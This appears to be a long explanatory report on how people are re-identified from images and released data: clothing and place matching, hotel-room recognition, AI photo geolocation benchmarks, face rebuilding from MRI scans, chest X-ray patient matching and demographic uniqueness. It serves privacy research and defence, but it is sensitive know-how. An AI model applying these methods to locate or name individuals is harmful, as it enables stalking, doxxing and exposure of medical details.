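An attacker who has a picture of a woman with her face covered could identify her through a picture taken at a bus stop an hour earlier. If the bus stop camera caught her face, the attacker can match the two pictures by her coat and then run a face recognizer on the earlier one. Matching by coat can work over an hour, but not if the only other pictures of her are from last summer. The attacker then has to rely on her build, her walk or an ear. Recognizing her walk requires video of her walking on both occasions. Collections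 of walking videos labeled with names are probably rare outside research and security agencies, while social media has plenty of named portraits, some of which show an ear in good detail.

Most of the other tests were also closed-world and had few candidates, with 50 clips in Chen and colleagues' test and around 200 people in the ear test. A march of 2,000 people, many in similar winter coats, offers far more chances for a wrong match.

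Errors in the body match are hard to notice afterwards. Suppose the match leads to the right clip 70% of the time, and the face recognizer then names the person in that clip correctly 95% of the time. The attacker gets the marcher's name in about two cases out of three (0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%). In most of the others, the attacker gets the name of a stranger in a similar coat, with an equally high face score because the stranger's face is clear. The score measures only how well the name fits the person at the bus stop. The link between that person and the marcher depends on the coat, so the attacker needs separate evidence to check this link, such as a matching gait or proof that the person at the bus stop was somewhere else during the march.

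## Identification by background and place

A publisher can hide a whole person, clothes and gait included, and still show where the person was. Attackers exploit this in two ways. In background matching, they find another picture of the same room, street or object. This can be accurate to a single room, but it works only if the attacker's gallery includes the place. In geolocation, they estimate where someone took a picture without having any other picture of that place, and the estimate may be off by a street or by a continent.

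### Matching two pictures of one place

Some matching software compares local features. It picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a picture frame, and describes the small patch around each one with numbers that change little when the camera moves. Then it pairs similar patches in the two pictures and checks whether a single change of viewpoint explains all the pairs. On a flat surface such as a wall, a change of viewpoint moves the point (*x*, *y*) to

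*x*′ = (*ax* + *by* + *c*) / (*gx* + *hy* + 1)

*y*′ = (*dx* + *ey* + *f*) / (*gx* + *hy* + 1).

Each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs are enough to find the eight unknowns, and any further pairs can be used to check the result. If 40 more pairs fit, the pictures almost certainly show the same wall or two copies of the same poster.

Checking the geometry of millions of pictures takes too long, so software usually searches with embeddings first. It ranks the gallery by cosine similarity,

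*s* = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖),

which is 1 when the embeddings **u** and **v** point in the same direction. An embedding reflects the general look of a scene, so it can match pictures that have no point in common, but it can also confuse two streets that look alike.

### Hotel rooms in trafficking investigations

Human traffickers often advertise victims with photographs taken in hotel rooms. Identifying the hotel may help investigators find other people taken there, according to the review *Computer Vision for Multimedia Geolocation in Human Trafficking Investigation* (2024). For privacy and legal reasons, investigators often cover the victim before the picture is analysed. Hotel recognition therefore shows what an attacker can learn from a picture even when the person in it is hidden.

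For *Hotels-50K*, Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues (2019) collected 1,027,871 pictures of 50,000 hotels. Most came from travel websites, but 55,061 came from travellers who photographed their rooms with TraffickCam, an app made for this purpose. The researchers trained a network to give pictures from the same hotel similar embeddings, then tested it on 17,954 photographs by other travellers. The top-ranked picture came from the right hotel 8.1% of the time, and at least one of the top 100 did 34.8% of the time. A random guess would name the right hotel 0.002% of the time. When the researchers covered part of each test picture with a large person-shaped mask, up to 85% of the picture's height, the scores fell to 4.2% and 24.0%.

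The scores are low partly because the gallery seldom includes the same room. Two rooms in one hotel may have identical headboards but different art and layouts, so no single change of viewpoint connects them and the geometric check fails. Rooms in different hotels of the same chain can look more alike than rooms in one hotel, as Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues (2021) also note in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset*. The first guess of Stylianou and colleagues' network was the right chain 42.5% of the time. Even a list of 100 candidates could help an investigator who already knows the city, because few of the candidates will be in that city.

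*Plug to Place* (Aftab, Adams and Scanlon, 2025) describes a later system that uses separate models for different kinds of object. It identified the right hotel nearly 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a network that used whole pictures, but the test included only 3,110 hotels. In *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications* (2024), matching lamps, beds and curtains separately raised accuracy only from 55.1% to 58.3%. The original Hotels-50K test was also closed-world, meaning that every hotel in it appeared in the training data. *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID* (2022) introduced tests with hotels and chains that were not in the training data.

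### Inferring a place from clues

Vision-language models, such as those behind current chatbots, are AI models that take both pictures and text. They can estimate where a picture was taken by combining clues in it with general knowledge about the world. Cars driving on the left, for example, rule out about two thirds of the world's population, which provides roughly 1.6 bits of identifying information.

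Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, sorted the clues that appeared in three models' written reasoning when the models placed a photograph in the right metropolitan area. The most common included architecture, vegetation, lighting, the text of street signs, licence plate patterns and types of rubbish bin. This ranking is only a rough guide to which clues matter, because written reasoning may not match how a model reached its answer.

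Broad clues identify a country more easily than a town. In *GeoAgent* (2026), models named the right country for 52% to 81% of locations but the right city for only 14% to 50%. Text can narrow the search much further, but it can also mislead. In one test by the AI company Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model correctly placed a pub in Cape Town, while two weaker models were misled by a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand.

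Software can also estimate a location without a language model. Chuzhoy, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpoint*, trained one network on pictures and another on map coordinates, so that a picture's embedding lies close to the embedding of the place where it was taken. Their system finds a few candidate locations in an index of 4.1 million geotagged photographs, then compares the picture with street views near each candidate. On one standard collection, the street-view comparison raised the share of pictures placed within 1 km of their true location from 9.1% to 33.0%. The system needs no photograph of the same building, but it can only return a location from its index.

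### How close the estimates come

The campaign group Privacy International warns in *Nowhere to Hide* (February 2026) that common AI tools can locate personal photographs even after someone has removed the GPS data. The report came out of a research project with three universities. For the same project, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues tested 25 models on photographs without metadata in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025). The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of pictures within 1 km in a collection that resembles social media posts. It placed 19.1% within 1 km on IM2GPS3k, a standard set of 3,000 Flickr photographs, and 11.6% within 100 km on street views from around the world.

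The 61% figure may be misleading because about 85% of the pictures in that collection contain text, such as a shop name, which probably made many of them easy. The researchers also seem to have used only about 100 pictures, since every model's score on the collection is a whole percentage.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) is a larger and newer test. It gave models 6,000 Flickr photographs from every continent, without metadata, search or other tools, and excluded pictures whose location nobody could identify, such as extreme close-ups.

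| Model | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 | 23.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 | 23.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 385 | 16.7 |

Median error alone is a poor measure of risk. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed many more pictures within 1 km. Even the best model missed by more than 37 km on half the pictures, though it placed nearly a quarter within 1 km, because some photographs contain a decisive clue and others almost none. Some of these old Flickr photographs may have been in the models' training data, but Anthropic found similar results on photographs from after the training period.

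Other methods have similar accuracy on IM2GPS3k. Chuzhoy and colleagues' system placed 20.5% of those pictures within 1 km and 47.4% within 25 km, with a median error of 40.4 km. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, report that GPT-5.5 placed 56.5% within 25 km. Their own system, which checks a model's guesses against maps and web searches, raised the share within 25 km from 45.1% to 63.2% on one collection, but only from 51.2% to 52.3% on IM2GPS3k.

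Luo and colleagues tested pictures closer to private life, taking 500 photographs in six Californian urban areas, many of them staged selfies or views of homes. GPT-5's median error was 4.35 km, compared with 37.22 km for 268 people without expertise. GPT-5 placed 17.4% of all the pictures within 564 metres of their true location, compared with 6.0% for the people. Californian law treats a location within that radius as sensitive personal information. The median excludes the 22% of pictures for which GPT-5 gave no usable address. Using a single state also kept the errors small, because a model that recognized California could rule out most of the world.

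Some models refuse to identify where a picture was taken. In Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a usable address for only 23% of pictures. Refusals offer little protection while people can turn to other models, such as Kimi K3, which has open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Chuzhoy and colleagues withheld their trained model because of the risk of stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them).

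### From a place to a person

An attacker can use a photograph's location to identify the person in it if they have a list of people who could have been there. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a newspaper interviews an anonymous employee of a company with 800 staff. It prints a photograph of the employee from behind, standing at a kitchen window, and mentions that the photographer visited on a Tuesday morning in March. The company wants to know who gave the interview. An AI model has estimated the window's location to within 1 km, and the company can compare that estimate and the time of the visit with every employee's home address and work schedule.

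| What the company works out | Employees left | Bits supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Works for the company | 800 | – |
| Lives within 1 km of the estimate | 12 | 6.1 |
| Was off work that morning | 3 | 2.0 |
| Lives on a high floor, judging by the view | 1 | 1.6 |

Together, these facts supply the 9.6 bits of information needed to pick one person out of 800, even though none of them includes a name. Linking tables of records by date of birth and postcode uses the same arithmetic.

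How accurate the location has to be depends on where the candidates live. If all 800 employees live in one city, an estimate accurate to 25 km rules out almost nobody, and the work schedule and the high floor would then leave about 67 people. But if the 800 are spread evenly over 40 countries, identifying the right country leaves 20 people, and the other two facts reduce that to one or two. A rough location estimate may therefore be enough to identify someone in an international organization.

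A wrong location estimate can also lead to the wrong person. The company will notice the mistake if the estimate falls in a city where no employee lives. But if it falls in the wrong district of the right city, where a dozen other employees live, the same steps may single out an innocent person. The best model in Anthropic's test missed by more than 1 km on 76% of photographs, so the company would need separate evidence before trusting the name. The list may also omit the right employee, who could have posed in a friend's kitchen.

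The date of a photo often comes from the publisher rather than the picture. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* compared chatbots in 2025. The chatbots identified the location more often than the date, and a wrong location often led to a wrong date. In the example, the newspaper would have protected its source better by leaving out the day of the visit.

Anthropic argues that the cost of an analyst's time has protected people from this kind of search more than secrecy has. The company in the example could do most of the work with a spreadsheet, but estimating the window's location would once have taken a specialist.

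### What cropping, stripping and blurring leave behind

Cameras and phones can store the time and GPS coordinates in a picture's metadata. Removing them is worthwhile because the coordinates can be accurate to a few metres, but any clues in the picture itself and its caption remain. The models tested by Grainge and colleagues and by Anthropic never had this metadata. Wang, Shao and Kim (2025), in *AI Knows Where You Are*, found that revealing captions substantially improved models' estimates for Korean street views.

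Cropping a photo around a person leaves nearby objects visible. Indoors, these could include an electrical socket, whose design depends on the country. Aftab and colleagues trained software to sort sockets into 12 types and work out the possible countries. This can rule out most of the world, but it can't identify a room. The software was right 96% of the time on sockets that it classified with more than 90% confidence.

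Even a tight crop around a face may include reflections. A stalker reportedly found a Japanese singer's address from a reflection in her eyes. After that case, Luo and colleagues photographed reflections in car bodies and glass, which were the hardest of their pictures to locate. Models placed an average of 3.5% of them within 564 metres of where they were taken.

Luo and colleagues also tried blurring the clues that gave away the location, but the models could still use others. *VeilLens* (2026) notes that location clues in street scenes are spread over the whole picture. In its tests, a picture counts as protected if the estimate is more than 10 km off. That much error would help the employee if the company is based in one city, but not if it is spread over 40 countries.

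Blurring the whole background removes signs and fine detail but largely preserves colour. Aftab and colleagues cite a study in which software comparing colour features listed the right hotel among its top 50 results more than 95% of the time on Hotels-50K pictures. The cited study's test was probably much easier than the one used by Stylianou and colleagues, who reported only 34.8% for the top 100. Still, an attacker could blur a whole gallery of rooms and train on it, as researchers have done with faces.

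### Rooms that no public picture shows

Most indoor scenes don't match any image that a stranger can search. Hotels publish pictures of their rooms, but few people publish pictures of their bedrooms, and a photograph of only a white wall and a sofa contains few clues to its location. Companies sell tools for harder cases, and GeoSpy's maker has advertised locating photographs taken indoors, according to *AI enabled geolocation*, Indicator's interview with one of its developers. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* reports, based on internal emails, that police in Miami-Dade County and Los Angeles have bought access to the tool. A vendor's demonstrations are weak evidence of how often a tool works on photographs of ordinary living rooms.

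The matching photograph does not have to be public, because the attacker may already have it. A landlord has pictures from the last time the flat was for rent, a former partner may have years of snapshots, and a social media company stores pictures that users have shared only with friends. Accuracy depends on which photographs are in the gallery. When Stylianou and colleagues left out the travellers' own photographs and relied on travel websites, accuracy fell from 8.1% to 4.7%.

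Private rooms may be even easier to match than hotel rooms. A landlord's picture shows the same room rather than a similar one, so a scratch on the floor and a crack above the door should line up under the geometric check. Mass-produced furniture is weak evidence, since thousands of people may own the same sofa. Someone can also expose themselves by posting one picture taken in their bedroom anonymously and another under their own name. If both show the same damaged door frame, anyone who finds them can connect the anonymous account to the name without learning where the room is.

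## Medical images and the reports released with them

A hospital that shares chest X-rays can delete the name, birth date and patient number from each file, but it can't cover the ribs, lungs and heart, because researchers need to see them. This anatomy differs from person to person and changes slowly. As a result, the parts of a medical image that are useful to researchers can often also identify the patient.

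### Faces in head scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan of the head is a three-dimensional grid of small cells, called voxels, that records the skin as well as the brain. Software can trace the boundary between skin and air and draw the patient's face. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues tested whether an ordinary face recognizer could match such drawings to photographs.

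In one study, researchers recruited 84 volunteers aged 34 to 89 who had undergone a research scan in the previous three months, and photographed each of them from five angles. They built a model of the face from each scan and used it to make ten photograph-like pictures. Microsoft's face recognition service then compared the photographs with the 84 scans. It ranked the right scan first for 70 volunteers (83%) and among the top five for 80. Guessing would have been right 1.2% of the time. The faces made from the scans had no hair or skin colour, and lying in the scanner had slightly changed their shape.

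The attacker in this test has named photographs and the research scans, and knows that the person being sought is among those scanned. *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* notes that finding a known person's scan in a small set is easier than naming an unknown scan, which could belong to anyone in the world. The easier task is still realistic, because someone who knows that a neighbour volunteered for a dementia study could use a holiday photo to look for the neighbour's diagnosis and memory scores.

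Face recognition has improved since 2019. A later version of the same service matched 97% of intact scans in a group of 157 people. Microsoft has since restricted access to it, so *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested free software on scans of 182 people. The software ranked the right person first in up to 59% of cases, compared with 92–98% for commercial systems.

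### Deleting the face and drawing it again

The usual protection is defacing, in which software deletes or alters the voxels that show the face. One common tool, QuickShear, calculates a plane between the face and brain and blanks everything in front of it. Another, PyDeface, fits a standard head to the scan and deletes what lies under a face-shaped mask. A third, mri_reface, replaces the face with an average one. Skull-stripping deletes everything except the brain. Some publishers now hide ears too. *The RSNA Intracranial Aneurysm (RSNA-ICA) Dataset* (2026) describes doing this with a neural network.

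Schwarz's team also tested defaced scans of the 157 people. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024) analyse the results in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*. Three popular defacing tools cut the match rate to between 3% and 10%. The recognizer did well on the few scans in which part of the face had survived. When the researchers filled the gaps with an average face, the match rate rose to between 28% and 38%. An average face contains no information about the patient, so the improvement must have come from surviving features that the recognizer could use only as part of a complete face.

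Jwa and colleagues then simulated larger searches, using random numbers in place of faces, tuned to reproduce the results for 157 people. The match rate fell from 38% to 8.6% among 6,500 candidates and to 0.6% among 865,000, roughly the number of adults aged 20 to 49 around Pittsburgh. Real faces may not behave like random numbers, but the match rate should still fall as the number of candidates grows. This gives little protection to a volunteer whose neighbour already knows about the study, since the neighbour may have far fewer candidates to search.

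An attacker can also replace the face removed from a scan with one predicted from the rest of the head. In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with diffusion models, the kind of image generator that Revelio uses on blurred photographs. Training required intact scans of 180 other people, which the researchers defaced to make pairs of intact and defaced scans. One model generates a coarse head, and another adds detail slab by slab. The researchers tested the models on 484 new people, 469 of them from a different dataset.

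For four defacing tools, the surface of the rebuilt face was closer to that of the real face than an average face was. A defaced scan therefore still contains information about the missing face, perhaps in the shape of the skull and the tissue at the edge of the cut. Surface distance doesn't measure how often a rebuilt face can be matched to the right person, because a face can be closer to the real one than the average face is and still resemble hundreds of other people. The attack failed on skull-stripped scans, where the rebuilt faces were further from the real ones than the average face was.

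Replacing the face has also held up so far. *Red Teaming mri_reface*, a 2026 conference poster by Gao, Kim and colleagues, tested three ways of recovering the original face after mri_reface had replaced it. The most advanced ran the tool a second time to identify the synthetic voxels, deleted them and rebuilt the area with a diffusion model trained for the purpose. The resulting faces looked realistic but were no closer to the real ones than an average face was. The test is more convincing than most because it used an adaptive attacker. However, Schwarz, who led the development of mri_reface, co-authored the poster, and nobody seems to have repeated the test independently.

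### The brain without the face

Skull-stripping leaves the brain, whose shape is also distinctive. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) matched skull-stripped scans of the same person across datasets using standard preparation software and direct image comparison, without training a network. Bajar and colleagues had earlier used brain features to re-identify 66–73% of people from defaced scans.

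Some researchers share embeddings instead of scans. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, computed embeddings with five public networks, none trained to identify people. With the network that gave the most accurate matches for each dataset, the nearest embedding came from the same person up to 99% of the time among 69 people and more than 90% of the time among 150, even though the scans were taken weeks to years apart. However, the set searched always included another scan of the same person.

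That condition protects most patients, because few people post their brain scans online. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, asked specialists to rate 34 types of brain data. Only unaltered structural MRI and CT scans, which can show a face, were classed as "identifiable". Other types can be distinctive but hard to link to a person. Pernet and colleagues argue that hospital records could make that link possible, but that outsiders are unlikely to have access to them. These are judgements by brain imaging researchers, who benefit from easier sharing, and the ratings leave out the age, sex and diagnosis details that usually accompany a scan.

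### Chest X-rays

A chest X-ray shows no face, but software can still tell whether two of them belong to one patient. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a twin network, also called a siamese network, to do this. It passes both images through identical copies of one neural network, which compute two embeddings of 128 numbers each, **z**₁ and **z**₂. It then computes

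score = *h*(**w** · |*h*(**z**₁) − *h*(**z**₂)| + *b*),

where *h*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights **w** and the constant *b* determine how much each difference counts, and the network learns them in training. A score near 1 means "same patient".

The researchers used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They trained the network on 400,000 pairs of X-rays from the same patient and 400,000 pairs from different patients. On 100,000 new pairs, half of each kind, it was right 95.55% of the time. Its AUC was 0.994, meaning that a randomly chosen same-patient pair would score higher than a randomly chosen different-patient pair 99.4% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

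Even at this accuracy, the network wrongly matched 1.8% of the pairs from different patients, so comparing one X-ray with the whole collection would return about 2,000 X-rays of other people. A version of the network that ranks X-rays by the distance between embeddings works better. It put another X-ray of the same patient first for 99.6% of the 25,596 test images. Without further training, it did so for 94.4% of images from another American hospital and 88.2% of a mixed collection of COVID-19 X-rays. *Channel and Spatial Attention in Chest X-Ray Radiographs*, a later study, reports 98% on the first hospital collection and 96% on the second.

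One version of the twin network recognized 97% of same-patient pairs taken less than a year apart and still recognized 86% of those taken twelve years apart. New disease in the later image barely affected its accuracy. Maps of the areas that most influenced the network highlighted the ribs, collarbones, lungs and heart. But Packhäuser and colleagues acknowledge that it may also match images partly by the equipment used or the way a hospital processes its files.

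### From two anonymous records to one name

Suppose one hospital publishes an X-ray with the patient's age and a diagnosis of emphysema, and another publishes a later X-ray of the same patient with the year and a finding of pneumonia. Neither dataset includes names, and the hospitals may never have exchanged data. An attacker can still use a twin network to match both images to one person and combine their details into a longer record, a process called person matching that does not reveal the patient's name.

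An attacker with one named X-ray of the patient can compare it with both datasets and attach the name to the emphysema and the pneumonia. Packhäuser and colleagues suggest that the attacker might get the X-ray from a stolen CD, an accidental release or a breach at a health insurer. Because the patient can't change their ribs as they might change a password, the same image would work on any future dataset that includes them.

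Altering the X-ray reduces this risk but does not remove it. In *LAPIS*, Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) trained a network to concentrate the information that identifies the patient in a small part of the network's internal code for an image, then replace that part with a blend from two other patients. They tested LAPIS and an older method, PriCheXy-Net, which slightly warps the image, against attackers trained on the altered X-rays. The "rebuilt only" row shows results for images that passed through the network with nothing replaced.

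| Released X-rays | Matching to another X-ray of the patient (AUC) | Original image found first (%) | Diagnostic accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.974 | 100 | 0.812 |
| Rebuilt only | 0.961 | 94.3 | 0.798 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 22.4 | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 34.7 | 0.786 |

An AUC of 0.791 means that two X-rays from the same patient still score higher than two from different patients about four times out of five. LAPIS was better at preventing matches to a patient's other X-rays, and PriCheXy-Net was better at hiding which original an altered image came from. The diagnostic column shows how accurate software trained on the released X-rays was on real ones. The average loss of accuracy was small, but LAPIS clearly weakened the detection of emphysema.

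When Paul and colleagues compared patients only with others whose X-rays had similar technical details, the AUC for rebuilt images fell from 0.961 to 0.921. This confirms that some of the match, though not most of it, comes from how hospitals take the pictures. The patients most exposed to matching, those with repeated X-rays, were also sicker. Half of their images showed a disease, compared with 26.7% of images from patients with only one X-ray.

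### What defacing costs

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing privacy and performance*, tested whether defacing affects software that studies the brain, even though it changes only the front of the head. They ran 600 head scans through each of three tools and compared how well AI systems performed on the results. The ventricles in the table are fluid-filled spaces in the brain, and an overlap of 1 means that the software's outline exactly matches an expert's.

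| Task | Intact | mri_reface | PyDeface | QuickShear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the ventricles (overlap) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Questions about tumours, software picks the slices (% correct) | 38.8 | 34.7 | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Questions about tumours, radiologists pick the slices (% correct) | 55.9 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 50.3 |
| AI-written CT reports (doctors' rating, 1 to 6) | 4.75 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.16 |

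Defacing reduced performance on tumour questions less when radiologists chose which slices of the scan the AI would see. It therefore seems to have disrupted both the choice and the reading of slices.

Wang and colleagues conclude that face replacement keeps performance within 3–5% of the original. The last row contradicts this, because the doctors' ratings halved even with mri_reface. Automatic scores that count words shared by the AI's report and the real one hardly changed, which suggests that such scores miss clinically important errors. The doctors' ratings also have problems, as one doctor gave exactly 5 to every report from intact scans. The AI seems to have trained only on intact heads, so training it on defaced scans, as Wang and colleagues recommend, might recover some of the loss.

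QuickShear also left recognizable facial features in 14–19% of scans and cut into other anatomy in 5–8%. Reviewers found no such failures with mri_reface, but they only inspected the scans by eye and did not run face recognition software. *Evaluating the impact of different deface algorithms on deep learning segmentation* (Ammar, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that defacing made deep learning models less accurate at outlining organs near the face but had little effect elsewhere.

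The faces in head scans can be useful to researchers. Gao and colleagues used them to predict CT-measured muscle density in the abdomen, thigh and shin. Predictions from defaced scans were significantly worse, and for the shin, only intact scans gave a statistically significant result. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend sharing either skull-stripped scans, with facial measurements taken beforehand, or intact scans under restricted access.

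Some scans may not need defacing. *A face-off of MRI research sequences by their need for de-facing* found minimal match rates for the common scans that record brain activity, blood flow or the movement of water, because they show the face poorly.

### The report beside the image

Altering an X-ray to hide a patient's identity achieves little if the accompanying report names the patient. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can find and replace names in 400 German discharge letters, 1,268 English court judgments, 5,994 news and other documents in three languages, and 58,636 emails. They recommend running 13 detectors, including simple rules, specialized networks and large language models, and replacing whatever any of them flags.

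This approach replaced 99.98% of the words in people's names in the discharge letters, leaving one of 2,800 mentions of a person in clear text. It also replaced 13% of the words that did not identify anyone. On emails, it replaced 99.06% of name words but also 38% of the rest. Maier and colleagues measured modest damage to medical content, with a program that extracts medications scoring 0.371 on the original letters and 0.346 after a similarly aggressive replacement.

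The researchers then attacked the results. Matching the most frequent substitute names to the most common real ones identified nobody. Another attack compared the words around a person's mentions in different documents. On the original emails, it ranked the right person first out of 3,697 candidates 71.98% of the time. After replacement, that fell to 0.93%, or to 3.94% if the attacker could train on labelled examples, which is still 146 times chance.

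Maier wrote in a post about the study that pseudonymizing clinical text "has become very safe". The claim is well supported for finding names in letters like these. The evidence that attackers can't match the letters is weaker, because the attack was right for only 2.73% of queries even on the originals. More than half the people appeared in only one letter, so there was no other letter of theirs to compare it with. The researchers had also inserted the names in the letters after someone had removed the real ones.

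Counting every type of identifier the software was supposed to replace, not just names, 9.5% of letters still contained at least one, affecting 13.3% of patients. The software caught only 61% of all identifiers in Arabic, compared with 99% in English. The test deliberately left dates in place, and Maier and colleagues say that a release that keeps dates should shift them.

Replacing a name with a realistic substitute can hide a person better than replacing it with a neutral label such as "person". Maier and colleagues gave a language model passages with one person's name hidden and asked it to choose the name from a list of ten. On court judgments, it was right 34% of the time with labels and 11% with substitute names, compared with 10% for guessing. The model probably remembered some of the published judgments, and the substitute names misled it. On the discharge letters, which are not openly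 available, it did little better than chance with either method. Anyone who knows the scheme can also turn the substitute names back into labels, which removes their advantage.

Most of the harm came from names that the detectors missed. When Maier and colleagues required two detectors to agree before replacing a word in the emails, the number of names left in clear text rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack became five times as successful.

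Publishing X-rays without their reports does not fully prevent someone from linking the two. In *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who already has a collection of reports and wants to match each one to a published X-ray. Public AI models that process both images and text can score how well a report matches an X-ray. On one dataset, the best model picked the right report out of 24,587 only 0.4% of the time.

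The attacker can do much better by using the details published with each X-ray. Keeping only reports with the same sex, age band and viewing angle left about 327 candidates. The attacker accepted only the 100 matches where the best report most clearly outscored the runner-up, and 67.68% of those were correct. The published details alone gave at most 24.99% accuracy. Adding the year of the X-ray, which few datasets publish, left about 24 candidates and made 99 of the 100 matches correct.

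These conditions favoured the attacker. Searching all 123,100 reports in the dataset lowered the success rate from 67.68% to 37.23%, and the attacker can't choose which 100 patients the matches will concern. The attacker also can't tell from the gap between the best-matching and second-best reports whether the right report is missing from the collection. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues removed the right report for half of the X-rays, 46% of the accepted matches concerned patients whose report had been removed.

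## Linking records across released datasets

Software that matched reports to chest X-rays did far better once it could use the sex and age band that hospitals publish with each picture. Details like these, called quasi-identifiers, don't include a name, but a combination of them can identify a person. An attacker can use them without a picture, as people did by hand long before language models made it easy.

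A record is unique if nobody else in the population has the same combination of details. That alone doesn't reveal whose record it is. Linking the record to a person requires another source that contains names and some of the same details, and a way to check the match. Suppose a hospital publishes a patient's blood pressure at twelve moments of one night. The series is almost certainly unique, but a stranger can't link it to anyone because no public list of names contains it.

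Inference means learning something about a person without finding their record. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives an example table of twelve unnamed patients. Only two of them are Black women born in 1965 who live in a particular postcode, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a neighbour of that description is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

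### How many people are alone in their combination

Suppose 8,000 people live in a postcode area. With 365 birthdays, 80 birth years and two sexes, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of sex and birth date. If the residents fall evenly over these combinations, each of a woman's 7,999 neighbours has a 1 in 58,400 chance of sharing hers. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 1/58,400)^7,999 ≈ 0.87.

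About 87% of the residents have a unique combination, and the other 1,000 or so share theirs, even though there are seven possible combinations for every resident. If the area had 16,000 residents, 76% would have a unique combination.

Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that sex, full date of birth and five-digit postcode made 87.1% of Americans unique, or 216 million out of 248 million. Hayes also got 87% with the formula used here, but the agreement is a coincidence because Sweeney used a different method. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006), Golle applied the formula to the census's actual counts of men and women of each age in each postcode and got only 61% for 1990 and 63.3% for 2000.

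Golle could not explain the gap without more detail about Sweeney's method, but guessed that part of it came from the coarser age data that the 1990 census published by postcode. Sweeney's description of the method points to a bigger cause. Sweeney divided each postcode's residents into eight age groups and compared the size of each group with the number of possible combinations. Sweeney counted everyone in a group as unique if it had no more people than combinations, and counted nobody in it otherwise.

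Some people must share a combination when there are more people than combinations, but people can also share one when there are fewer. Among 23 people, for example, at least two are more likely than not to have the same birthday. Sweeney counted all 37,077 residents of one New York postcode as unique because no age group had more people than combinations. By the formula, about half would be unique.

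The rule can also undercount. In the postcode of the State University of New York at Stony Brook, 4,666 residents were aged 19 to 24, slightly more than the 4,380 combinations for those ages. Sweeney counted none of them as unique, although about 1,600 probably were. But most Americans lived in postcodes where their age group was below the limit, so the overcounting had a much larger effect.

Even by Golle's lower figures, people whose full date of birth is public have little anonymity. The table gives the percentage of Americans in 2000 who were unique by sex, place and date of birth.

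| Date of birth | With postcode | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Year and month | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Full date | 63.3 | 14.8 |

People who are not unique may still share their details with very few others. For example, 43.6% of Americans were in a group of five or fewer people with the same county and full date of birth. The risk rises quickly after the age of 50 because fewer people of each age are alive. By contrast, a 19-year-old woman in the university town of College Station, Texas, shared her sex, postcode and year of birth with 3,744 others.

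### Unique in a sample

Most published datasets cover only part of a population, which makes people look more distinctive than they are. In 2015, de Montjoye and colleagues reported that knowing four purchases could single out 90% of people in the credit card records of 1.1 million customers. In *On Re-identification: Not Really Unique in the Shopping Mall*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a critic simulated 22 million cardholders, drew a 5% sample, and found that 90% of the sample could be unique even if less than 1% of the population was.

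A person can look unique in a small sample without being unique in the population, because the sample usually leaves out the other people who share their details. If everyone shared their details with exactly two other people, nobody in the population would be unique. But the chance that a 5% sample includes neither of those two people is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, so about 90% of the people in the sample would look unique. An attacker who matched one of their records to a named person with the same details would have only a one in three chance of being right.

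In 2019, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a way to estimate uniqueness in the population from a sample, in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They fitted a statistical model that learns how common each detail is and which details tend to occur together, such as widowhood and old age. The model estimates the probability *p* that a random person has a given combination. In a population of *n* people, the chance that a person with that combination is unique is then

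(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),

which is the formula from the postcode example with a different *p* for each record. Tested on 210 populations, the method distinguished unique people from others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.97, where 0.5 would be guessing.

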